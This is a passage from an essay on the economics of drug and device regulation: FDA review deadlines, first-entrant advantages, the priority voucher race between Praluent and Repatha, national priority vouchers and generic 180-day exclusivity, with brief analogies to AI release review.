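
FDA officials disputed the data. Carpenter answered with a 151-page memo and released the raw data. He admitted that the study had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. In the corrected analysis, the rate for the 226 comparison drugs rose to 5 percent, and the link with deadlines remained, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

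The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues covers a longer period. Its first half analyzes only the timing of approval for 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimates the chance, in each month of a review, that the FDA will approve a drug still under review. For priority drugs under the fee law, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and from there it fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. Before the law, there was no such peak in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the original deadline and in month 10 after Congress shortened it. It is hard to see what besides the deadline could have moved the peak.

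The second half of the paper follows 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006 to see what happened after approval. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. These figures adjust for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers short of time give too little attention to the last steps, such as writing the label and planning risk management. A missed deadline is visible at once and can cost the agency money, whereas the harm from a poor approval may take years to appear.

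In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject this conclusion. They say that the 2012 data contain clear errors and that the analysis omits obvious confounding factors. After they corrected the data and added those factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was also the lead author of a 2008 reply to the earlier study.

The evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they made approvals worse. Safety withdrawals are rare, so in a sample of 337 a few reclassified drugs can change the result. Better data also would not remove the selection bias. Reviewers can finish a clean application early, but a drug with a doubtful safety record may occupy them until the last month, and it would probably have more trouble later even if nobody had rushed. However, the comparison group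 includes drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, which presumably worried reviewers at least as much.

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, studied review speed in general, counting serious adverse reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001 and adjusting for how many people used each drug, how ill they were and how novel the drug was. Drugs with faster reviews had more serious reactions, and Olson's estimates include an 11 percent increase in deaths from those reactions. Once Olson accounted for speed, the fee program itself made little difference. These results only partly support Carpenter and colleagues, because a standard drug approved in its fourth month counts as fast in Olson's study but is approved well before its deadline.

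Berndt and colleagues (2005) compared the periods before and after the 1992 law and found no change in the share of new drugs later withdrawn from the market. This is somewhat reassuring about the law as a whole, but the law added reviewers as well as deadlines. Rushed decisions could still have caused harm if the extra reviewers prevented enough mistakes to offset it. The withdrawal rate also doesn't count drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning.

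Even if faster review did cause some harm, patients also gained from getting useful drugs sooner. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimates that quicker access under the fee laws saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its upper bound for the harm is about 56,000 years, which assumes the laws were to blame for all the damage done by drugs that were submitted under them and later withdrawn. That assumption favors the critics, but the estimate again leaves out harmful drugs that stayed on the market. In a VoxEU article, Philipson and a co-author also argue that regulators are not the only check on unsafe drugs, since doctors avoid poorly tested products and patients can sue.

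In these studies, the regulator's staff may be rushing, but the companies have already finished their trials. A release gate with a short time limit could therefore reduce racing among developers and still let through poorly checked products. The 30-day limit in the June executive order on AI creates some of the same time pressure, although no fees depend on it.

### Why the first drug for a disease gets through faster

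A deadline limits the average wait, but racing depends more on how the wait differs between a leader and its rivals. Dranove and Meltzer (*Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?*, 1994) measured the time from a drug's first patent application anywhere in the world to its FDA approval. The average rose from 3.5 years to 13.5 after Congress tightened the rules in 1962, but more important drugs were approved faster than less important ones. This measure includes development as well as review, so some of the difference may come from companies hurrying their best products.

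Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, looked only at the FDA's review time. They ranked 1,080 new drugs by order of entry into the market for each disease, using applications from 1950 to 2006. Later entrants waited longer. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of entry order added 3.6 months to the expected review time.

The difference between consecutive drugs is much smaller. Stern reports that, in the same research, moving from first to second added just over a week to the wait, or about 1.2 percent. Stern separately estimates, from 693 drugs submitted between 1977 and 2007, that each later place in the order added about 2 percent. At that rate, if the first drug for a disease waits 19 months, the tenth waits nearly four months longer.

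It would be natural to suspect that established companies use their influence to keep later rivals waiting. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, shows that the same pattern can arise when companies have no influence at all. In the model, an agency watches trials to learn how dangerous a drug is. Observed harm after time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true danger, σ is the amount of noise in the trials, and z(t) is a random term with mean zero and variance t. If the agency estimates danger by dividing observed harm by time, the typical error is σ/√t. Waiting four times as long only halves the error, so each extra month of review teaches the agency less than the month before.

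The agency cares about its reputation for protecting the public. This reputation is useful to the FDA, whose refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, helped it win wider powers in 1962. Because an approval is hard to reverse, the agency in the model keeps reviewing until the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

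Patients affect when the FDA ends its review. People with an untreated disease, especially if they have organized as AIDS patients did, can make delay politically damaging for the agency. Once they have one treatment, there is less pressure to approve a second, so the agency can be more careful and takes longer to review it, even if the second drug is known to be better.

The 2010 study supports this explanation over corporate influence, because the pattern depended much more on differences between diseases than on differences between companies. It also found that the 1992 fee law did not change early entrants' advantage, so deadlines seem to have shortened the wait without changing who waited longest.

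In Carpenter's model, a company that has submitted many products also gets faster decisions, even if its safety reputation is below average, because the agency is less uncertain about it. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* examined 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000 and attributed large companies' faster approvals mainly to the agency's familiarity with them and to early entry. A newcomer may therefore gain less from filing first than an established company would.

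All these studies of review times are limited to drugs the FDA eventually approved. If weak pioneering drugs tend to fail to win approval, the pioneering drugs in the data are unusually good, and the FDA might have reviewed them quickly even if they had not come first.

### Why the first medical device waits longer

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found the opposite pattern for medical devices. The first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than the next one.

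The study covers high-risk devices such as pacemakers, heart valves and stents (small tubes that hold an artery open). Since 1976, these devices have needed FDA approval, which requires clinical evidence much as it does for drugs. The FDA sorts devices by design and function into narrow groups called product codes. Stern treated the first application in each code as the pioneer and compared devices with drugs over the same years.

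| | New drugs | High-risk devices |
|---|---|---|
| Approved products in the sample | 693 | 847 |
| Average review | 23.5 months | 18.1 months |
| Average review for the first product in a group | 19.3 months | 21.5 months |
| Change for each later place in the order | About 2% longer | About 1% shorter |
| Products with expedited review | 44% | 10% |

The extra wait for devices falls almost entirely on the first entrant. When Stern removed the pioneers from the data, the relationship between order of entry and review time disappeared. The 7.2-month figure compares each pioneer with the first device submitted after the pioneer's approval, when the FDA had already completed a full review of a similar device.

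One possible reason is that reviewers need time to understand a new technology. To test this, Stern sorted heart devices into eight groups by function, each containing several product codes. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it gave some later designs new product codes, for example because they used two electrodes inside the heart, although reviewers already understood the basic technology. The first device in a new code still took five to seven months longer to approve, with no clear additional delay if it was also the first in its functional group.

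Stern's conclusion that technical novelty matters little may be too strong. Eight groups contain only eight devices that were first of their function, and the margin of error on their extra delay is about ±11 months. The test shows that a new product code causes delay even when the technology is familiar, but it could easily miss a delay caused by unfamiliar technology.

Stern's preferred explanation is that neither the company nor the reviewer knows what a good application should contain. Drug trials follow a standard pattern, but device trials vary much more because surgeons may implant or use each device differently and the law accepts several kinds of evidence. In one extreme case, Acorn Cardiovascular thought in 2002 that it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took another three years and cost $30m.

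### Clearer rules for newcomers

If uncertainty about the evidence causes the delay, written criteria should shorten it. Stern looked at nine product codes for which the FDA published guidance after it had already approved several devices. Review times for later applications fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. The average fell from 15.4 months to 8.8 for stents that release a drug, and from 14.3 months to 9.4 for devices that treat abnormal heart rhythms by destroying small areas of tissue.

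The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Only 15 of the 64 applications in the raw comparison came after the guidance. The FDA also tends to write guidance once it has learned how to judge a product, so some of the improvement might have happened without the guidance. Because the guidance dates from 2008 to 2010, some slow reviews that began afterwards may have ended too late for Stern to count.

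Guidance issued after several approvals comes too late to help the first company to seek one. The FDA's Breakthrough Therapy Designation, which began in 2012, offers help earlier. Senior regulators advise the developer of a promising drug for a serious condition throughout development, so the company can learn what evidence they want before it runs its trials. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) reports that a study in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* found the program brought drugs to market sooner while maintaining safety standards.

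This qualifies Olson's finding that faster review reduced safety. Advice can save time by preventing badly designed trials, which a shorter deadline cannot do. However, the FDA picks drugs with strong early results for the program, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from the advice.

Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators* summarizes research by Parker Rogers (2023), who found that easing approval requirements for medical devices can increase innovation and improve safety, with particular benefits for small and inexperienced companies. Extending this to 2,500 types of moderate-risk device could bring gains of up to $55bn a year. Safety may improve because companies take more care when they can't rely on FDA approval to protect them in court. Rogers' results may not apply to the high-risk devices that Stern studied, where a single failure can kill.

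Stern's finding about guidance applies most directly to AI. A developer whose model falls under the unpublished August framework is in much the same position as the maker of a new kind of device. Publishing the criteria could shorten reviews without lowering the safety standard. It would also let every developer prepare for the same test, as the FDA's common evidence standard did for Covid-19 vaccine developers.

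### What each pattern rewards

FDA drug review slightly increases the reward for hurrying. If the first drug for a disease gets a review about a week shorter than the second, two companies that file a day apart will launch about eight days apart. Lead pass-through on the day that decides the order is therefore about 8, and the eight-day lead is worth roughly $115m at $100m a week. This pass-through is far lower than the 182 created by 26 weeks of exclusive sales, and it matters only when the race is close.

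Priority review can create a much larger reward, because it makes the FDA's drug gate partly a competitor-tracking gate. A drug can qualify because no satisfactory alternative exists. Once the FDA approves a rival's drug, a company that has not yet filed may no longer qualify on that ground and could face a ten-month review instead of a six-month one. Filing just before the rival's approval could save four months, worth about $1.7bn at the same prices. The effect is weaker for a company whose drug is clearly better than the rival's, since a significant improvement also qualifies. A company can also get priority review by buying a voucher, as the makers of the cholesterol drug Praluent did in their race with Repatha.

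In Stern's full sample of devices, the first device in a product code spent about 5.5 months longer in review than the second. If that average applied to two companies with similar devices, and one filed a month before the other, the later filer would launch 4.5 months earlier. Each company would therefore prefer its rival to file first, and pass-through would be negative around the point where the filing order changes.

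This calculation probably exaggerates the advantage of being a close second. If two applications arrive a month apart, both companies may have to wait while the FDA works out how to judge the devices. A company that files a year or two later is more likely to benefit from what reviewers learned from the first device.

A company that is far ahead still gains from going first. Pioneers in Stern's data were alone on the market for an average of 3.8 years, or 2.8 years for heart devices. Without the extra 7.2 months in review, the average pioneer might have had about 4.4 years, so the delay took away roughly a seventh of that time. Stern estimates that this reduces a device's lifetime revenue by about 8 percent. In a discussion hosted by the research-training program IGERT (2013), Stern said that approval times shorten a device pioneer's period alone on the market but extend a drug pioneer's.

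The penalty affects whether a company wants to be the pioneer, but it doesn't discourage racing by a company that has already decided to be one. If that company's review takes 7.2 months longer whenever it files, pass-through is 1, as with any fixed delay. The AI coverage rule could also affect whether a company wants to be the pioneer.

Some evidence suggests that device makers respond in this way. Stern compared heart-device companies and found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers. A long review is harder on a small company that is running out of money. But small companies may also avoid new markets because pioneering research is expensive, and the comparison can't fully separate the two reasons.

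It also doesn't show whether the companies that went first cut corners. The FDA's records begin with an application, so they don't directly measure how hard a company pushed its staff or which optional tests it skipped. They also leave out any devices that companies abandoned before applying. The Mercatus Center reports that an extra two and a half months of review in a disease area is associated with about one fewer drug in development, which suggests that slow review can reduce the number of competitors. That link could also have another cause, since diseases that are hard to treat may have both long reviews and few promising drugs.

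Votes on FDA advisory committees are another kind of evidence about what followers want. These committees of outside experts advise the agency on new products, and some members have financial ties to companies. In another part of the dissertation, Stern analyzed votes by more than 1,500 people at 110 meetings. Members with financial conflicts were 18 percent more likely to vote for a new device, but no more likely to vote for a new drug. The difference came from members with ties to the applicant's competitors. Stern's explanation is that an approval makes entry easier for later devices, so a competitor can benefit from the pioneer's success.

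Under device review, a follower may have to wait for the pioneer's approval to find out what the FDA will accept, so delaying the pioneer can delay the follower too. A competitor would have the opposite interest under a gate that holds the leader until others are ready, because the leader's delay would give it time to catch up.

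## Praluent and Repatha: a month's lead bought with a review voucher

Drug companies can buy a faster FDA review without having a better drug. A priority review voucher gives a drug the six-month priority deadline instead of the standard ten months. The economist David Ridley and colleagues proposed these vouchers in 2006, and they became law the next year, according to *New Research Predicts Market Share for Drug Makers*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. Companies earn vouchers by developing drugs for neglected tropical diseases or rare childhood diseases, and these drugs often bring in little money. They can then use the voucher on a more profitable drug or sell it to another company.

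The FDA requires the same evidence with or without a voucher. A company that uses one pays an extra fee, which the agency sets each year, as RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports. The faster review uses staff time that might have gone to other applications, so it could delay them. In the best-known case, the voucher changed which of two rivals came first, but the FDA still decided on the slower one by its deadline.

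### How Praluent overtook Repatha

Praluent and Repatha are injections that block PCSK9, a protein that makes the liver worse at removing LDL ("bad") cholesterol from the blood. Amgen developed Repatha. Sanofi and Regeneron, the developers of Praluent, were slightly behind. On July 30, 2014, Regeneron (2014) announced that the partners would use a voucher for Praluent. They bought the voucher for $67.5m from BioMarin, a maker of rare-disease drugs, according to Fortune's *Regeneron vaults ahead of Amgen in race to market cholesterol drug* (2015).

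Amgen submitted Repatha four weeks later, on August 27, according to the FDA's *Deputy Division Director Summary Review* (Smith). The Antibody Society's database dates Praluent's submission to November 24, 89 days after Repatha's. For both drugs, the FDA's review deadline was counted from the end of a 60-day check that the application was complete, so Praluent's six-month review took eight months and Repatha's ten-month review took twelve. The FDA approved Praluent on July 24, 2015 (Regeneron, 2015), and Repatha on August 27 (Amgen, 2015).

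The voucher turned an 89-day deficit into a 34-day lead. The FDA took the full time allowed to review each drug. If it had done so no matter who held a voucher, the race could have ended in four ways.

| Who uses a voucher | Repatha approved | Praluent approved | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | August 27, 2015 | Late November 2015 | Repatha, by about three months |
| Praluent only (what happened) | August 27, 2015 | July 24, 2015 | Praluent, by 34 days |
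| Repatha only | Late April 2015 | Late November 2015 | Repatha, by about seven months |
| Both | Late April 2015 | July 24, 2015 | Repatha, by about three months |

Each company gains four months from a voucher whatever the other does. But if both use one, they launch in the same order and with the same gap as if neither had. Two close rivals could therefore bid up the price of vouchers without either gaining on the other, although patients would get both drugs sooner.

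Once its rivals announced their plan to use a priority review voucher, Amgen's only effective response would have been to use one too. Filing faster would not have saved its lead, because even to tie with Praluent it would have had to submit Repatha by July 24, 2014, six days before the announcement.

### Whether the voucher encouraged haste

A voucher leaves lead pass-through at 1, like any review of fixed length, but it changes how early a company has to file to win. Sanofi and Regeneron could have spent another month on their application and still launched at the same time as Repatha. So a voucher can reduce the pressure on the company that holds it, because the company no longer has to save that time in its own testing. A rival that expects a close race may feel more pressure if it learns about the voucher early enough to respond.

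There is no sign that either company submitted unusually little data. Regeneron (2015) reported data on more than 5,000 patients, and Amgen (2014) reported about 6,800. Both companies filed before finishing the large trials that would show whether their drugs prevented heart attacks, but the FDA allowed this. It had told Amgen in July 2012 that some broader uses, such as taking Repatha without another cholesterol drug, would probably need that evidence. In 2015 Smith recommended approval for a narrower group of patients than Amgen had requested. The FDA limited Praluent to much the same kind of patient, so the voucher doesn't seem to have made the FDA more lenient.

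Being second brought Repatha one small regulatory disadvantage. Young monkeys whose mothers had received Praluent during pregnancy showed a weaker immune response, and Amgen had not examined infant monkeys' immune systems in its own study. Because the problem might affect every drug of this type, FDA reviewers recommended adding the Praluent result to Repatha's label. In Stern's device data, by contrast, followers benefited from what reviewers had learned from the pioneer.

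The $67.5m bought more than a month's lead. The voucher also let Sanofi and Regeneron start selling four months sooner, which would have been worth something even if Repatha had never existed.

### Sales after the launch

Praluent's lead did not last. Each drug had worldwide sales of about $10m in the rest of 2015. Repatha led in 2016, with about $141m to Praluent's $116m. By 2018 Repatha was selling about $550m a year and Praluent about $307m, which gave Repatha 64 percent of their combined sales. Worldwide sales are an imperfect measure of the US lead, because Repatha was first in Europe. Amgen announced Repatha's European authorization on July 21, 2015, before either drug was approved in the US, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *FDA Approves Amgen's Repatha to Lower LDL Cholesterol* (2015).

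The 34-day lead also came when few patients could get either drug. Both had list prices above $14,000 a year, and insurers initially rejected most prescriptions. A first mover usually hopes that doctors will get used to its product before another arrives, but doctors had little chance to get used to Praluent while insurers were still deciding whom to cover.

Insurers and the companies that manage their drug benefits then used the competition between the two makers to negotiate better terms. In late 2015 CVS Health chose Repatha over Praluent for its main list of covered drugs. In 2018 Express Scripts chose Praluent after Sanofi and Regeneron offered a lower net price. Amgen cut Repatha's list price by about 60 percent later that year, to $5,850, and Praluent's makers matched it in early 2019. Launch order did not stop either buyer from choosing the drug with the better deal.

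Amgen was also first with the evidence that mattered most to doctors. In March 2017, its trial of 27,564 patients found that Repatha reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events by about 15 percent. That June, Amgen asked US and European regulators to add the results to the label (Amgen, 2017). Praluent's trial showed a similar benefit a year after Repatha's. Amgen's lead in outcome data was about ten times as long as the approval lead Sanofi and Regeneron had bought.

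A patent fight made Praluent's future uncertain for much of this period. Amgen sued in October 2014, and in January 2017 a federal judge ordered Praluent off the US market. An appeals court suspended the order before it took effect, and the Supreme Court ruled against Amgen's patent claims in 2023. In the meantime, an insurer choosing a single drug had some reason to prefer Repatha, because a court might still remove Praluent from the market.

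The case doesn't prove that the voucher was worthless. Without it, Praluent would have launched about three months after Repatha instead of a month before, and might have sold even less. But a one-month lead clearly didn't protect Praluent from a rival with earlier trial results and a stronger legal position. If the $67.5m paid off, it probably did so by bringing forward Praluent's larger sales in later years, since the drug earned so little in its first few months.

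### How much a longer lead is worth

For a more general estimate, Régnier and Ridley (2015), in *Forecasting Market Share in the United States Pharmaceutical Market*, studied 50 drugs that the FDA approved between 1988 and 2009. Twenty-nine were the second of their kind to reach the market, 13 the third and eight the fourth. Régnier and Ridley concentrated on drugs that US and French authorities considered little or no better than existing ones, so that quality would not explain differences in sales. They measured each drug's peak share, which is its highest monthly share of prescriptions in its first four years.

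For the second drug in a class, their estimate is

peak share = 0.23 + 0.46 × promotional share − 0.009 × delay − 0.06 × new competitor

Promotional share is the drug's share of its class's spending on advertising and sales visits during the drug's first year. Delay is the number of quarters since the first drug's launch, capped at 14. The last term applies only if a third drug arrives. The average second drug had 53 percent of promotional spending. With that share and no third drug, the equation gives these results.

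| First drug's lead | Second drug's predicted peak share |
|---|---|
| 34 days | 47% |
| 6 months | 46% |
| 1 year | 44% |
| 2 years | 40% |
| 3.5 years or more | 35% |

A 34-day lead lowers the second drug's peak share by about a third of a percentage point. The second drug could offset that by raising its share of promotional spending by less than one point. Régnier and Ridley calculate that a voucher that saves a second drug four months would add 1.2 points to its peak share. For a $1bn drug, that is worth $12m in the peak year, on top of the benefit of selling sooner.

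Launch order seems to matter much more than a few months' delay. With equal promotional shares, a third drug's peak share was 18 points lower than a second drug's. Part of this gap arises because a third drug always has at least two competitors. A third drug's arrival lowered the second drug's share by 6 points, so the gap within a three-drug market was about 12 points, still as large as the effect of three years of delay.

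These estimates are weakest for very short leads. Régnier and Ridley measured delay in quarters, so the estimate for a 34-day lead extrapolates their line below the smallest gap they recorded. Their typical prediction error was about 3 points, roughly nine times the estimated effect of a 34-day lead. The sample also contains no first entrants, so it can't directly show what Praluent gained by moving from second place to first.

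An older rule of thumb gives a very different answer for close races. *Order of Market Entry* (1995), a review of marketing research, reports that a later drug's share relative to the first drug's is roughly one divided by the square root of its place in the order of entry. Under this rule, the second drug sells about 71 percent as much as the first, and the fourth sells half as much. With only two drugs, the first gets 59 percent of the market and the second 41 percent. The evidence for medicines came from prescription anti-ulcer drugs.

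Under the older rule, a drug that launches one day late does as badly as one that launches five years late. In a class with $1bn of annual sales, launching a day before a rival instead of a day after would be worth about $170m a year. Régnier and Ridley estimate that each day of delay costs a second drug only about $100,000 in its peak year. Two nearly tied companies would have a strong reason to rush if the older rule were right, but very little reason if the value of a lead grows steadily with its length.

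Praluent's case fits the second view better, though a single case with so many other influences can't settle the question. In the anti-ulcer market itself, Zantac reached the US about six years after Tagamet, the first modern drug of its type, and still overtook it. Berndt and colleagues (1995) examined marketing and price in that market as well as launch order. The square-root rule may describe a typical latecomer's initial handicap, but good marketing or a better drug can overcome it.

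Other studies confirm that first movers tend to sell more over the long run. *Order of Entry Effect and Effects of Drug Relabeling* (Yan, 2018) found that their market share was about 23 percentage points higher than followers' over their first five years. *Size and dynamics of order-of-entry effects in pharmaceutical markets* covers the largest national markets and reports that early entrants' advantage grows after launch and then slowly declines. Neither result is specific to leads as short as Praluent's. Many first movers had years alone on the market, which gave them time to build a reputation and sign contracts.

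Schulze and Ringel concluded in 2013 that a drug's medical advantage over others in its class usually influenced its commercial success more than how early it reached the market. This gives companies some reason to finish a good trial even if a rival might file first. That reason is weaker when buyers can't easily tell which product is better, or when the extra testing would reveal only rare harms.

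DiMasi and Faden argued in 2011 that companies developing follow-on drugs are usually racing the pioneer rather than waiting for it to succeed, and are already running trials before the first drug wins approval. A regulator that delays the leading drug is therefore likely to help competitors who are already close behind.

### The national priority vouchers of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA announced a new kind of voucher that companies can't buy or sell. Officials choose the drugs and aim to decide on each in one to two months. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five grounds for selection. Three concern medical need or innovation, and the other two are affordability and moving drug manufacturing to the United States. A company could therefore get a faster review by building a factory or cutting a price, though neither makes its drug easier to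 review.

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, named nine voucher recipients in October 2025. The total eventually reached 22, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of those drugs, several at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. The approved drugs included a gene therapy for inherited deafness and Merck's Lipfendra, the first pill that blocks PCSK9 and so a new competitor for Praluent and Repatha.

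The advertised one to two months left out earlier steps in the process. Reuters reported in December 2025 that companies had to send manufacturing data and a draft label at least 60 days before the final application. Reviewers could then spend up to 60 days checking that the application was complete before a final review of about two months. The whole process could take six months. Eglovitch (2026) noted in *This Week at FDA* that Makary's claims of speed had drawn public doubts by March 2026.

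### Lilly, Novo Nordisk and the pressure on reviewers

The contest over weight-loss pills shows how a company can race after finishing its trials. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk both won vouchers on November 6, 2025, Lilly for its pill and Novo for Wegovy. Their executives stood beside President Trump that day as the White House announced price deals with both companies, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA reveals 2nd round of 'national priority' voucher winners*. Novo also had a weight-loss pill, which it expected to launch in December or January.

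Lilly first asked the FDA for a decision on its pill in January. Reviewers set a date of May 20, and Lilly then argued for March 30. Internal documents seen by Reuters show the company mentioned its White House deal in these exchanges, while acknowledging that the FDA decides independently. The commissioner's office wanted to cut the completeness check from 60 days to one week. The two sides eventually agreed on two weeks, according to the Associated Press (2026).

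By mid-January the target was April 10. On April 1 the FDA approved the program's first new molecule, probably Lilly's pill. If so, Lilly got its approval seven weeks before the reviewers' original date. Under Régnier and Ridley's equation, that would add about half a percentage point to a second drug's peak share. Analysts expected obesity drugs to sell $150bn a year by the early 2030s, and half a point of that is about $750m a year. This estimate is rough because the equation comes from much smaller markets, but it helps explain why Lilly argued over weeks.

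The danger was hurried reviews rather than shortened trials, as with the FDA's ordinary deadlines. According to the Associated Press, officials pushed staff to keep Lilly's application moving even though some data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing. A senior official reportedly told reviewers they could overlook regulations if the science was sound. The FDA's drug center had lost about a fifth of its staff in a year.

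Reviewers still delayed some drugs. Reuters reported in January 2026 that they had held up a Sanofi diabetes drug by more than a month after reports of serious side effects, including a death. They also took two extra weeks over a Disc Medicine drug because of concerns about its trial data and potential for abuse. Two outside experts found these delays reassuring. But Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new drugs office, called the program's timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers," according to RAPS's *DIA*.

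### Objections to official discretion

The sharpest complaints concern how officials picked the winners. Companies applied with a 350-word statement, and senior officials also approached some companies directly. The Associated Press reported that two senior FDA officials declined to sign approvals because they doubted the program's legal basis. It also reported that a committee of senior leaders decided by vote, and that staff reviewers had no vote. But the FDA says on its website that the decision stays with the usual product center.

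In a June 2026 letter published by the consumer group CSPI (2026), opponents of the program objected to political selection and the risks of such short reviews. Drug industry groups asked the FDA to be more open about the program and about what would replace the pilot, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*. A company that doesn't know how officials choose can't predict whether a competitor will gain several months.

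If a voucher gets one company a two-month review while its rival's takes ten months, the rival has to file more than eight months earlier to launch first. Cutting a week of tests would make no difference, so a rival that knows about the voucher may as well finish its testing. A rival that doesn't know might rush its testing even though it can no longer launch first. The old vouchers could also change which company launched first, but any company could try to buy one, and everyone knew how much time it would save.

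Officials can avoid changing the order in which close competitors finish by treating them alike. In April 2026 the FDA gave vouchers to three companies working on psychedelic treatments, two of them with versions of psilocybin for depression. If both psilocybin drugs got equally fast reviews, neither company would gain on the other, though companies without vouchers would still fall behind.

The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May 2026, though five of the 12 approvals came after his departure. Reuters reported on November 12 that the agency had shelved the program, but the health department said it was continuing and under revision. McGovern reports that career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still in the program, so the manufacturers can no longer count on a decision within two months. Dan Troy, a former chief lawyer at the FDA, had warned in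 January that a program without a basis in written law could easily disappear.

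## Generic drugs: exclusive sales for the first to file

In 1984, Congress created a reward that makers of generic drugs compete for. The first company to challenge the patents on a brand-name drug can win 180 days as the only such generic on sale. This reward makes rivals wait, whereas a review voucher speeds up one company's review.

A generic has the same active ingredient, strength and form as a brand-name drug. Its maker can rely on the brand's clinical trials instead of running its own, so the brand's patents are often the main obstacle. The maker can wait for them to expire, or it can tell the FDA that they are invalid or don't cover its product. A brand company that sues within 45 days can delay approval for up to 30 months while the case proceeds, according to the Federal Trade Commission's report *Authorized Generic Drugs* (2011). A typical challenge costs the generic maker about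 $5m, and a win can help every other generic maker too. To give companies a reason to pay for a challenge, US law offers the first to file one 180 days of exclusive generic sales.

### How filing order became the prize

For years this reward caused little racing. The FDA gave it only to a first filer that had also won its patent case, and just three applicants qualified between 1984 and 1998. Two appeals court decisions in 1998 ended the requirement to win, so the first company to submit a substantially complete application with a patent challenge could qualify. By July 2003, more than 60 generic drug applications (ANDAs) had earned exclusivity, according to the FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003).

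Companies often knew the first possible filing date years in advance. If a brand-name drug contains a new active ingredient, generic makers normally can't apply until five years after its approval, but a company challenging a patent can apply after four. Several companies could easily have their applications ready by the first day they could file. New patents on older drugs created similar dates. A brand company has 30 days to report a new patent to the FDA, and generic makers often aimed to file exactly 30 days after the patent came out.

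Applicants and their representatives started to line up outside an FDA building, and some camped next to it. They waited from one day to more than three weeks. The building's owners eventually banned the lines because they were worried about safety and liability.

It made financial sense for a company to camp for three weeks, because filing an hour before its rivals could win it six months of exclusive sales. The camping did nothing to improve the drug or bring it to patients sooner.

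### Sharing the first day

In July 2003 the FDA announced that it would treat every company that filed a patent challenge on the first day as a first applicant. During the 180 days of exclusive sales, the agency can approve generics from any of these companies but not from later filers. It saw "no public health reason" to reward a company for beating another by minutes or seconds. It also considered choosing the first applicant by lottery, which would have been random, or by time stamp, which would have led to arguments over video evidence.

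The FDA had proposed the same rule in 1999 and withdrawn it in 2002 for unrelated reasons. This time it thought the queues were urgent enough to skip public comment. *A New History and Discussion of 180-Day Exclusivity* (Korn, Lietzan and Scott, 2009) explains that Congress put the rule into law that December. Congress also added several ways to lose exclusivity. For example, a first applicant usually forfeits its exclusivity if it can't get tentative approval within 30 months of filing. Forfeited exclusivity does not pass to the next company in line.

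Sharing works best when generic makers know in advance which day will be the first for filing. Only about a quarter of brand-name drugs have the four-year filing date. For most others, a generic maker can file whenever it is ready and doesn't know when its rivals will, so filing a day before them can still win the whole 180 days. FDA's *Paragraph IV Patent Certifications* (2025), the agency's list of patent challenges, shows only one first-day application for many drugs.

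South Korea partly addresses this problem. According to *Moderating the impact of patent linkage on access to medicines*, it offers nine months of exclusivity, and a company can still qualify if it files within 14 days of the first challenge. But the company must also be the first to win its case, so the race continues after filing.

### Why the first generic keeps its customers

The first generic tends to keep a larger share of the market even without legal exclusivity. Canada has no equivalent of the 180-day exclusivity period. In *The importance of being first*, Hollis (2002) studied sales of all drugs there that faced their first generic competitor between 1994 and 1997. Being first seemed to raise a company's share of generic sales by around 30 percent for at least four years.

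Shajarizadeh, Grootendorst and Hollis (2015), in *Newton's First Law as Applied to Pharmacies*, found a boost of roughly 25 percent about six years after entry. They point to inertia in pharmacies' choice of which generic to stock. This makes sense for nearly identical products, because a pharmacy gains little by switching unless the new supplier is cheaper. Praluent and Repatha, by contrast, competed partly on trial results, and an early launch mattered less.

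The estimates for the United States are larger. *Pioneering advantage in generic drug competition* (Yu and Gupta, 2014) modeled sales of 49 drugs that lost patent protection between 1992 and 2000, allowing for prices and advertising. The first generic had an 80 percent higher market share than the second for at least three years, according to a summary in Alvarez & Marsal's *Pay for Delay*. Few of these leads can have come from 180-day exclusivity, since the FDA rarely granted it before 1998. But none of these studies assigned launch order at random, and companies that launch first may also be better at selling.

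An authorized generic is the brand company's own drug sold without the brand name. The brand company can legally sell one during the first filer's 180 days because it already has approval. The FTC estimated that an authorized generic cuts the first filer's revenue by 40 to 52 percent during the 180 days and by 53 to 62 percent over the next 30 months. It based these estimates on commercial price and sales data, combined with records it had ordered from more than 100 drug companies.

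Early entrants kept much of their business after the exclusivity ended. In markets with an authorized generic, the first filer quickly took about 40 percent of spending on the drug. It still had just over 30 percent once other companies could enter, even though the number of generic manufacturers rose from about two to nearly seven. Total spending was shrinking as prices fell, so even a company that kept its share lost revenue.

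### One day's lead before and after 2003

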